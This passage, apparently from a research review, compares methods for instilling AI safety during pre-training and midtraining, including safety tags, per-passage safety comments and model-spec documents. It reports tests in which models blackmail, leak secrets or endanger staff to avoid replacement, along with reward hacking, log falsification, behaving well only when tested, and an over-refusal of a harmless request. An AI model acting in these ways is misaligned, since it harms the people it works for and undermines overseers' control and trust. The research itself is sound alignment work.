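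A developer planning to use SafeBeam would therefore start early, and one planning to use ordinary decoding would wait a little. But an early start was not best under SafeBeam against adversarial prompts designed to get past the safeguards. The models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these prompts much better than the other two. Under ordinary decoding, the starting point made no clear difference to how well the models resisted them.

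Sam and colleagues offer a separate explanation for each decoding method. SafeBeam depends on the model's ability to predict the harm marker, and a model that has seen the marker since the beginning has had more training at predicting it. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to tell safe from harmful text using the models' internal representations. The classifiers did best on models that had seen tags from the start, which supports the explanation.

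For ordinary decoding, they suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge first, and that safety data at the very beginning may teach it only shallow rules. They have no comparable test of this idea. The classifier results suggest the opposite, since without tags an earlier start still made safe and harmful text slightly easier to separate.

Under ordinary decoding, the models whose safety data started at 0% or 20% of pre-training complied with harmless requests slightly more often than the other two. Under SafeBeam, starting early led to slightly more refusals, but the remaining answers were more helpful.

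#### Timing or amount?

The four models received different amounts of safety data, because the mixture that contained it covered 600, 480, 240 or 0 billion tokens, depending on when it started. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that more safety data did not always make a model safer. If only the amount mattered and more was always better, the model that started at 0% would have done best in every comparison.

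This reply rules out the simplest explanation based on amount, but there could still be a best amount of safety data, with too much being as unhelpful as too little. A model that started at 20% might then do well because it saw 480 billion tokens of the mixture instead of 600 billion, regardless of order. To separate the effects of amount and order, the team could have compared that model with one that saw the mixture for the first 480 billion tokens and safe text for the last 120 billion.

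Such a run would also have shown what early safety data does when only ordinary text follows it. The three models that received safety data started receiving it at different points, but all of them kept receiving it until the end of pre-training.

It is also hard to judge how much of the difference is noise. The error bars for ordinary decoding come from five rounds of sampling answers, so they do not show how much a second pre-training run with the same start would differ. Each run took 32 H100 GPUs about a week, so repeating all four would have been expensive.

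#### Effects on general ability

The model that received safety data from the start of pre-training averaged 37.2% on seven standard tests. The average was 36.7% when safety data entered 20% of the way through, 35.6% when it entered at 60%, and 36.1% for the model trained on safe text only. Sam and colleagues conclude that early safety data does no obvious harm and may help slightly.

Most of the apparent benefit comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the four models scored 12.7%, 10.0%, 5.8% and 6.0%. Without TriviaQA, their averages would be 41.3%, 41.2%, 40.5% and 41.1%, which are too close to rank. The models that started early probably did better on TriviaQA because they read more of the rewritten pages, which keep facts that a filter throws away.

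### Adding documents at the end

Tice and colleagues also tried adding their synthetic documents about well-behaved AI later in training. These documents had sharply reduced harmful choices when they were present throughout pre-training. One version included them only in midtraining, the last 9% of base-model training. Another included them only in the extra billion tokens after midtraining, which make up about 0.2% of the whole run. Half of those extra tokens were replayed data. Each late version used 0.5 billion tokens of the documents, about a tenth as many as the model that had them throughout.

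Before post-training, documents about well-behaved AI changed behaviour more when they were added only late in pre-training than when they were included throughout. Documents about misbehaving AI also had a larger effect when they came late, making base models worse. After post-training, the model that saw good documents throughout did better, choosing the harmful action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only in the final billion tokens. Without any such documents the rate was about 35%, so the late version achieved roughly nine tenths of the improvement with a tenth of the data.

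Even half a billion tokens may have been more than necessary. Tice and colleagues tested checkpoints about every 8 billion tokens during midtraining and found that the rate of harmful choices usually reached its final level early in midtraining. But with only one model of each kind, a two-point gap after post-training could easily be due to chance.

The late versions also lost less general ability on average. These are scores after post-training, as a share of the maximum:

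| Test | No documents | Throughout | Midtraining only | Final billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Average of seven tests | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Tice and colleagues describe these losses as minor, which mostly fits the averages, but scores on some individual tests fell much further. Adding documents throughout training lowered scores by 11 points on both ARC Easy and PIQA. The resulting PIQA score of 0.55 is not far above guessing, because each question has two options. Both late versions lost 6 points on MMLU, although the team writes that it stayed largely consistent.

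The cause of these losses is uncertain. The web text's developers had tuned its mixture on several of the same tests, so adding almost anything could lower the scores. The models trained with documents throughout also received their data in a different order. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of an 11-point drop comes from the documents.

Sam and colleagues found slightly better scores with an early start, while Tice and colleagues found slightly worse ones. The difference may come from the data each team added. Sam and colleagues used rewritten web pages, which cover thousands of subjects and restore facts that would otherwise be missing. Tice and colleagues used documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which cover one narrow subject and add little that would raise scores on a general test.

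Developers have a strong practical reason to add alignment data late, even if it works slightly less well, because they can start from someone else's base model. Model spec midtraining does this, teaching conduct between pre-training and fine-tuning.

### Why might late data count for more?

A simple model of training shows how the timing of data affects its influence. Take one parameter $\theta$, and suppose that the data at step $t$ pulls it towards a value $x_t$. If the loss has curvature $h$ and the learning rate is $\eta_t$, each step gives

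$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t h\,(\theta_t - x_t).$$

After $T$ steps, the final value of $\theta$ is a weighted sum of its starting value and all the $x_t$. The weight on the data from step $t$ is

$$w_t = \eta_t h \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_s h).$$

The factor $\eta_t h$ is the strength of the pull at step $t$, and the product is the share of that pull that survives later training. Late data has fewer steps after it, so more of its influence survives, but its pull is weaker to begin with if the learning rate has fallen by then.

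The table gives an example in which $\eta h$ is 0.001. In one column the learning rate stays constant, and in the other it falls steadily to zero over the last 1,000 steps. The weights are scaled so that the last step under a constant rate has a weight of 1.

| Steps before the end | Weight, constant rate | Weight, falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
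| 500 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The latest data has the most influence when the learning rate is constant. If the rate decays, the data seen just as the decay begins has the most influence, and data from the last 100 steps has less than half the influence of data from 2,000 steps before the end.

This fading depends on the curvature. If $\eta h$ is 0.00001, data from 5,000 steps before the end keeps 95% of its weight under a constant learning rate, so it counts almost as much as the last data seen. Recency therefore matters most where later text keeps changing the same parameters. This may apply to documents about AI, because ordinary web text also discusses AI and could gradually undo their effect. Real models use more complicated optimisers and their parameters interact, so the formula shows only the direction of each effect.

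The learning-rate schedule in Tice and colleagues' experiments favoured late data. Their midtraining stage raised the learning rate again after pre-training, so the documents added then could still change the model a good deal. That stage also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, the same format as the test, which may have helped the model apply what it read.

#### Closeness to the later task

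Data added late in pre-training may also help by resembling the training that comes next. Liu and colleagues tested this with skills rather than conduct. They pre-trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, mixed in more specialised text partway through, and then fine-tuned them on one of four tasks. For the largest model, a mixture with 20% code cut the loss after fine-tuning on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, and a mixture with 12% mathematics cut the loss after fine-tuning on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. Code did not help much with GSM8K, nor mathematics with Python.

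To measure closeness, they compared how often each token appears in two sets of text. If $M$ is the specialised text, $W$ the web text and $T$ the later task, the advantage of the specialised text is

$$\mathrm{PA} = \mathrm{prox}(M, T) - \mathrm{prox}(W, T),$$

where $\mathrm{prox}$ is the similarity of the token counts. In the smallest model, this number had a correlation of 0.87 with the improvement after fine-tuning, though the relationship was weaker in larger models.

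Instruction data, the addition most relevant to alignment, hardly changed the loss on any task, including LIMA, a small set of chat demonstrations. But it had less opportunity to affect the loss than code did, because it made up only 5% of the mixture and was added about two thirds of the way through training, whereas code made up 20% and was added after the first tenth.

Liu and colleagues also explain why a better starting point should reduce forgetting. Suppose that fine-tuning takes $K$ steps at a small enough learning rate $\eta$, and that the curvature of the old loss never exceeds $C$. Then

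$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_K) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) \le -\eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta_k)^{\top} \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta_k) + C\eta\,\big(L_{\text{new}}(\theta_0) - L_{\text{new}}^{*}\big),$$

where $L_{\text{new}}^{*}$ is the lowest possible loss on the new task. The sum is large when steps that help the new task also help the old one. The final term is small when the model already does well on the new task before fine-tuning begins, as it should after midtraining on similar text.

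This is only an upper limit, and the actual savings varied. Adding mathematics to the mixture lowered the web-text loss after GSM8K training from 3.134 to 3.018. Adding code brought a much larger gain on its own task but lowered the web-text loss by only 0.005.

#### Evidence for starting early

The same experiments give a reason not to wait too long. For their two smallest models, Liu and colleagues varied both when code entered training and its share of the data. When code entered early, a share of 80% gave the best results on code. When it entered after 105 of the 128 billion tokens, a share of 80% did much worse than 10%.

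Some of these runs come close to the comparison that Sam and colleagues lack, and in them starting earlier helped. One model had 20% code for the last 65 billion tokens and another had 30% for the last 44 billion, so each saw about 13 billion tokens of code. The one that started later did worse. A third model, with 10% code from an even earlier point, did better than both, although it saw less than 9 billion tokens of code.

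Liu and colleagues conclude that models have a window in which they can still adapt to new kinds of text. The learning rate could explain part of this more simply. It followed a cosine curve, and if that curve ended at zero, the rate would have been about 26% of its peak after 84 billion tokens and 8% after 105 billion. In the simple model above, rates that low would greatly reduce the effect of late data. They would not explain why 80% code did worse than 10% at the same late start.

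These findings need not conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, whose midtraining stage raised the learning rate. The two teams also taught different things. A small model has a lot to learn before it can write code, whereas documents about conduct may mostly change which of two familiar actions a model picks. Training on data added late could be enough to change that choice but too short to teach coding.

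Keeping some general text in the mixture also helped. When the 160-million-parameter model trained on 20% code from an early point, its losses after fine-tuning were 2.134 on Python and 5.079 on web text. When it instead switched entirely to code after 83 billion tokens, the losses were higher, at 2.219 and 5.369, even though it saw about twice as much code. This gives some support to replaying older text in a late stage, as Tice and colleagues did, although the two runs also started on code at different times.

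Protection against forgetting appeared later than the gain in coding, becoming visible only around step 20,000, about 30 billion tokens after the code was added. A final stage of one billion tokens might therefore change a model's behaviour without protecting it against forgetting.

### A safety comment after every passage

Tags at random positions do not show a model which words are harmful. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a method called Safety Reflection Pretraining, which instead puts a short comment after each passage.

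They split each document into passages of up to 100 words and use a small classifier to label each one. A comment after each passage gives the label, which is either safe or unsafe plus the kind of harm. An end-of-text marker follows every unsafe label, so the model learns to stop there. Putting the label after the text teaches the model to check what it has just written, whereas Korbak and colleagues' conditional training puts it before the text so that a developer can ask for good text.

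Li and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, adding the comments in pre-training, in supervised fine-tuning, in both, or not at all. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave unsafe help in adversarial tests on three sets of harmful requests.

| Where the comments appeared | DirectHarm4 | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 21.2 | 35.7 | 64.2 |
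| Pre-training only | 22.4 | 60.2 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 4.9 | 7.4 | 17.7 |
| Both | 2.9 | 1.6 | 7.5 |

Adding comments only during pre-training did not help, and the model did much worse on AdvBench than the one without comments. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations probably taught the model to leave the comments out. Adding comments only during fine-tuning achieved more than 80% of the total improvement on all three sets, and adding them to pre-training as well lowered the rates further.

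The model with comments in both stages saw far more of them than the model with comments only in fine-tuning, so timing and amount again changed together. The extra practice seems to improve judgement. The model that saw comments in both stages recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the model that saw them only in fine-tuning, but it also raised slightly more false alarms.

The comments reduced general ability only slightly. The model with comments averaged 46.8% on six standard tests, compared with 47.6% for the model without them, and was no more likely to refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues' released model did worse on harmless requests. It declined to write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, on the grounds that the style was inappropriate.

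Frequent comments worked best. Smaller models gave unsafe help on 21% of the HEx-PHI requests with a comment at least every 100 words, 27% at 200 words, 39% at 300 and 33% at 1,000. Beyond 300 words, wider spacing made no consistent difference.

#### Why clean data may not be enough

Li and colleagues argue that a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. To test this, they created training data about invented drugs and their health effects. A model may say what a drug does, including its side effects, but must not name a drug that causes a given harmful effect. They pre-trained small models on different versions of the data, taught them all to refuse forbidden questions, and then tried to get past the refusals.

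The model still gave the forbidden answer in 31% of tests after every forbidden statement was removed from pre-training, apparently because it had learned to reverse the permitted facts. When the forbidden statements were rewritten as warnings, the rate was 43%. Removing all mention of harmful effects brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73% to 54%. With safety comments, the rate was 8% and accuracy was 75%.

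Rewriting did worse than filtering here, although it had helped Maini and colleagues. In the artificial world, the dangerous information is the link between a drug and its effect, and a model can still learn that link from a warning that names both. Much harmful web text is harmful because of its attitude or purpose, which rewriting can change.

#### Limits of the comments

The comments protect a model only while it keeps making them. After benign fine-tuning on mathematics, the model gave almost no unsafe answers. However, Li and colleagues had mixed about 30 of their own training examples into the fine-tuning data and prompted the model to begin with a comment. Without these two measures, the rate of unsafe answers rose to 21%. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it rose from 7% to 80%. A company that controls both fine-tuning and use could apply the measures, but the publisher of an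 open model could not enforce them.

Labelling a whole pre-training corpus also takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters and found that, among those that saw comments only in fine-tuning, larger models were much better at judging safety. They therefore suggest that larger models might need comments in only the later part of the corpus, but they have not tested this.

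## Does a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning make alignment generalise?

An intermediate stage can make alignment generalise, but the published results conflict. Researchers working with Anthropic trained two 32-billion-parameter models on documents that explained how the models should behave, then fine-tuned the models, and harmful actions in agent tests became rare. OpenAI tried different documents on a different model and found no clear benefit in its own agent tests. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results differed, though smaller experiments provide evidence about some of the possible causes.

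### Why demonstrations are not enough

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on conversations in which it declines to give out a customer's home address. The assistant could learn to protect people's privacy, or only to refuse requests that mention addresses. Both lessons fit every demonstration, but they lead to different behaviour when someone asks for a customer's medical records.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of the problem. For two principles $A$ and $B$ and a set of demonstrations $D$,

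$$\frac{p(A \mid D)}{p(B \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid A)}{p(D \mid B)} \times \frac{p(A)}{p(B)}.$$

The first ratio on the right compares how well the two principles predict the demonstrations. If both predict them equally well, the ratio is 1, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not change the odds. The outcome then depends on the last ratio, which represents the model's leaning towards one principle or the other before fine-tuning. A neural network does not calculate these odds, but the formula shows why a developer might try to change that leaning before fine-tuning the model.

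*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning that is meant to make alignment generalise. A model spec is a developer's written account of how its model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In the added stage, the model is trained on varied synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. Fine-tuning on demonstrations then teaches the model to act on what it learned from these documents.

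### One set of cheese preferences, two values

Li and colleagues first tested the method on a deliberately trivial case. They wrote conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences might come from valuing affordable things or from favouring American products.

They then wrote two specs, one for each explanation, and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each. They fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese conversations. The model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in unrelated areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the model trained on the documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but given ordinary instruction tuning without the cheese conversations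 showed the values less strongly.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They point out that documents praising American products might make a model more pro-American whatever the fine-tuning contains. To show that the documents change what the model learns from the cheese conversations, the two together must do more than the sum of their separate effects. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value, this requires

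$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}} > 0.$$

Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with the documents, 45% with the cheese conversations and 60% with both. The documents add 15 points with or without the cheese conversations, so the expression is zero and the conversations have revealed nothing about the value.

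Baines and colleagues calculated this for both values in all six models. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the strongest effect for America, 0.16, and none for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo showed the reverse. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of this variation. The cheese experiment shows that documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous data, but not that they do so reliably.

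### Fewer harmful actions by agents

Li and colleagues then applied the method to a more serious problem. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger.

They wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. In their experiments on the amount of fine-tuning data, the documents about this spec totalled 41 million tokens. The fine-tuning that followed used only short conversations of one question and one answer, without tools. To do well in the test, a model therefore had to apply what it had learned in a very different setting, where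 good behaviour meant accepting its own replacement.

The strongest comparison method was fine-tuning on similar conversations in which the assistant also wrote out its reasoning about the spec. The table gives the percentage of harmful actions that Li and colleagues reported and the percentage that Baines and colleagues found when they retested the same released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: reported | Qwen2.5-32B: retested | Qwen3-32B: reported | Qwen3-32B: retested |
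|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

Li and colleagues write that neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone came close to this result. This clearly holds for Qwen2.5, but for Qwen3, adding the documents lowered the rate by only 7 points more than fine-tuning alone, or 3 in the retest. Baines and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning and got similar rates. They reused the parameter changes that Li and colleagues had released from the document stage, so they confirmed the fine-tuning and the test but did not repeat the document training.

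Training on documents and then fine-tuning without written reasoning also beat fine-tuning with written reasoning, on both models. This could be useful to developers who read a model's reasoning to check for bad intentions, because training on the reasoning might make it a less accurate record of the model's intentions.

#### How much fine-tuning data the documents save

Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Training on the documents lowered the rate of harmful actions at every fine-tuning size. On Qwen2.5, a model trained on the documents needed about a fortieth as much fine-tuning data to reach the same rate. On Qwen3, it needed about a sixtieth as much without written reasoning and a tenth with it. These comparisons exclude the document tokens. Needing less fine-tuning data is most valuable when good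 demonstrations are expensive.

The advantage shrank when there was plenty of fine-tuning data. With the largest fine-tuning sets, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents, as long as the demonstrations included reasoning. A harder test might still have shown a difference between the two versions. Li and colleagues also warn that the method might not add much to large-scale reasoning training.

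#### Rules with and without reasons

Li and colleagues compared three versions of a spec with the same five rules to find out what a spec should contain. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one split each rule into many smaller rules, with about as much text as the explanations. All three versions used the same amount of training data.

Explanations and extra rules both reduced harmful actions, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations. The figures for Qwen3 were 6%, 2% and 0%.

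The advantage of giving reasons may depend on which reasons are given. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, adapted the method to another model and found that giving reasons made little difference. Their version with reasons derived every rule from American interests, which is a weaker argument for honesty than most people would give.

### OpenAI's negative result

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tested the synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues had made about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. It started with a pre-trained model similar in size to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which the AI behaves well, trained another on the same amount of text about AIs that behave badly, and gave a third no midtraining.

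All three copies then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training so it could not hide or strengthen the effect of the documents. The three finished models were about equally capable.

On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, the model trained on good documents did best and the one trained on bad documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three models chose the acceptable action much more often. The gaps were smaller still on the questions from a textbook, which were less like the documents.

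The order did not hold in seven tests based on conversations. These measured, among other things, compliance with OpenAI's model spec, deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT use, and willingness to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on five of the tests. Good documents led to better behaviour on the blackmail test, and bad documents did so on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs that affect people's long-term well-being.

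On every conversation test, models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment might make the subject more prominent to the model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. Tice and colleagues were similarly surprised to find that documents about misbehaving AI seemed to improve behaviour after post-training.

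The three models did not rank consistently on the agent tests either, which measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks. The model trained on good documents did best at not colluding with other agents or falsifying logs, but worst at checking long documents honestly. The models' average scores across all the agent tests did not differ significantly.

### Teaching concern for animals

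A third experiment, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), tested concern for animals, a value that ordinary alignment training rarely covers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh generated about 2,500 documents, many in the style of institutional reports, that linked this concern with being a helpful AI assistant. They compared training on these documents with training on a similar number of questions and answers in which an assistant was considerate towards animals. Another language model graded the trained models' answers to 26 questions about situations such as farming and city planning.

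| Unrelated instruction examples seen afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents had a large advantage at first, but almost none after both models were trained on 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction data. Most of the advantage disappeared within the first 2,500 examples. After that, both models improved, and the one trained on questions and answers caught up.

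The comparison has two serious problems. The model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million tokens about animals, 27 times as many as the 0.19 million for the model trained on conversations, which learned only from the assistant's short replies. Both models started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had already instruction-tuned, so the documents did not really come between pre-training and fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this order could explain why their effect faded, whereas the one Tice and colleagues found lasted.

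Some of what the model learned carried over to new subjects. The documents never mentioned people, but models trained on them showed more compassion towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density. This difference remained after ordinary instruction tuning.

### Which differences matter?

A third set of results comes from Kutasov and colleagues. With a large set of their constitution documents and stories, the rate of blackmail in their tests fell from 65% to 19%. Compared side by side, the three experiments differ in almost every respect:

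| | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Explain a model spec | Discuss Claude's constitution and tell stories about good AIs | Show AIs in high-stakes scenarios |
| Models | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Mostly smaller Claude models | Similar in size to o4-mini |
| Fine-tuning afterwards | Demonstrations of the spec | Mostly general conversations | Mathematics, code and reasoning |
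| Reinforcement learning | None in the main comparison | On harmlessness, in a separate test | On mathematics, code and reasoning |
| Agent tests | Large improvement | Large improvement | No clear change |

The amount of text cannot explain the pattern in any simple way, because OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues.

#### The kind of document

OpenAI's documents described how fictional AI systems behaved, while Li and colleagues' documents explained principles that the model itself should follow. But stories can also work. Kutasov and colleagues significantly reduced harmful choices with only 14 million tokens of stories, none specifically about blackmail. The stories reflected Claude's constitution, and many later ones narrated the character's thoughts in difficult but ordinary conversations.

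How the documents relate to the model may matter more than their form. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained two base models on documents that favoured animal welfare. The model whose documents also said that AI assistants care about animals became noticeably more compassionate.

Training on documents may also add a new association more easily than it replaces an old one. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to earn reward) as a harmless way to help developers find those flaws. The model defended this view even in debate. But when reinforcement learning taught it to exploit such flaws, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, a new association, worked as intended.

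This could explain the success of the cheese experiment, since few models start out strongly associating cream cheese with affordability. It could also explain OpenAI's result, if web text had already taught the model to expect AIs in such situations to misbehave. It fits Anthropic's work less well, because the stories used in that work also had to counteract science fiction about dangerous AI.

#### Alignment demonstrations after the documents

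Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that demonstrations matter, because they tested documents and fine-tuning separately and together. Models trained on documents without alignment demonstrations showed far more harmful behaviour than models trained on both. OpenAI's model had no such demonstrations, so a weak result in agent tests is roughly what we would expect from Li and colleagues' findings.

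Demonstrations must also agree with the documents. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one approach or the other. They then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both approaches lead to the same crew. In later tests where the approaches led to different crews, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

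Replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the other approach sharply changed both models' choices. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Bayes' rule suggests why so few examples can do this. Suppose a profit-seeker would make the choice in each new example 90% of the time and a charter-follower 10%. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by 9, so seven are enough to outweigh prior odds of a million to one against it. The other 8,028 examples fit both approaches, so they don't change the odds.

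The effect was less fragile in the agent test. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the good demonstrations with harmful ones, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 31% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 65% if it had not. When they replaced 20%, even the model trained on the documents took harmful actions about 67% of the time, the same rate as without any added training.

The documents also didn't reliably teach rules that the demonstrations left out. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains shrank when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. Some of the apparent learning from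 principles may therefore come from examples in the documents.

Good demonstrations can also greatly reduce harmful behaviour without training on documents. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. This cut its rate of harmful actions from 22% to close to zero. The model also had to generalise from this training, because the user faced the dilemma in the conversations, whereas the AI faced it alone in the tests.

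#### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI's model went through substantial reinforcement learning after it was trained on the documents, which could have weakened their effect. But its scores on the questions closest to the documents fell only slightly, if at all, during reinforcement learning. The model kept at least part of what it learned from them, so forgetting does not fully explain its other results.

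Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Their test used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The test therefore doesn't show whether the benefits would last when rewards depend only on correct mathematics or code.

Baines and colleagues compared training methods more directly, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to teach crew assignment to a Gemma model already trained on documents about the charter. In all the training tasks, following the charter and choosing the lowest price led to the same crew. The documents increased charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could write out its reasoning first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose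 the cheaper crew anyway.

This is good evidence that the method of later training matters, though it comes from one artificial task. The team added the changes from document training to a finished Gemma model, instead of running the stages in order, to keep the model's ability to reason.

#### Model size

The results do not follow a simple trend with model size. Baines and colleagues found that their documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model in any amount they tried, but did affect models with 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used documents to teach a 120-billion-parameter model that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context. After fine-tuning on risky advice inside that context, the model gave such advice less often outside it. This result did not replicate reliably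 in 30- and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family.

O'Brien and colleagues think the training settings may be responsible. If so, one failed run at a new size is weak evidence that the approach cannot work at that size. The same caution applies to OpenAI's experiment, which used one set of documents and one model size.

#### Recognising a test

Documents about AI alignment might teach a model to recognise alignment tests, and so to behave well only when it thinks someone is watching. OpenAI raises this possibility but did not control for it. Test recognition could help explain why good and bad documents both improved some scores, since either kind would make the model familiar with alignment.

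The same doubt applies to the positive results. A spec about the fear of being shut down is close in subject to a test about being replaced, even if the documents do not describe the test. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pre-training ended before Anthropic published its test scenarios, so the models could not have memorised the scenarios, though a model could still detect that a situation looks staged.

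Asking a model about its values doesn't reliably show how it will behave. In the crew experiment, the model trained with the 164 conflicting examples and the model trained without them discussed and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, but one followed it and the other mostly did not.

Experiments within a single set-up show that alignment demonstrations and the type of later training both matter, but the effects of document content, model size and whether the model recognises that it is being tested are harder to separate. OpenAI could test several of these factors at once by training its model on documents about a spec, with and without matching demonstrations, and measuring behaviour before and after reinforcement learning.

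### What developers say they do

Anthropic says it uses this stage in its products. Kutasov and colleagues report that the company has applied the techniques in their paper to every production Claude model since Claude Opus 4.5. They also report that the documents, the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning each reduce misalignment.

They also give a reason to use documents rather than only conversations. Models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately, and invented fewer details about it, than models trained on the same content converted into questions and answers. On open-ended questions about values, the models trained on documents did slightly better, but the difference was less clear. Because the content was the same, the comparison is unusually direct evidence about format.

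It is harder to tell how much the documents contribute to the finished models. Claude Opus 4.5 took no harmful actions in the agent tests, but Anthropic had also improved the demonstrations and reinforcement learning tasks used to train it. Training on scenarios that resembled the test had already brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but it still behaved badly more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. This suggests that the later changes improved generalisation, but it doesn't show which of them was responsible.

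OpenAI presents its work as a preliminary experiment and does not say whether its products use midtraining. OpenAI chose midtraining partly because this stage is less risky to test than a change to pre-training, and it is still interested in other kinds of documents. Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have more effective methods than the public ones they tested.

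## Does alignment survive the training that follows it?

Alignment sometimes survives long further training on harmless data. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can undo it, even in a model whose pre-training included text about well-behaved AI throughout. More training on good conduct then removes almost all of the bad behaviour in standard tests, but some remains in contexts that resemble the bad data.

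When a model loses its refusals during later training, the cause is probably the same as when it loses knowledge. Once the developer moves on to other data, nothing in the training objective preserves the refusals.

Researchers have reported losses of alignment since at least 2023, when Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could make an aligned model less safe even when users didn't intend it. More recently, Maini and colleagues found that small models complied with harmful requests again after further training on school mathematics, and Sam and colleagues found that the effect depended partly on when safety data entered pre-training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why alignment is so easily lost.

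### The argument from compression

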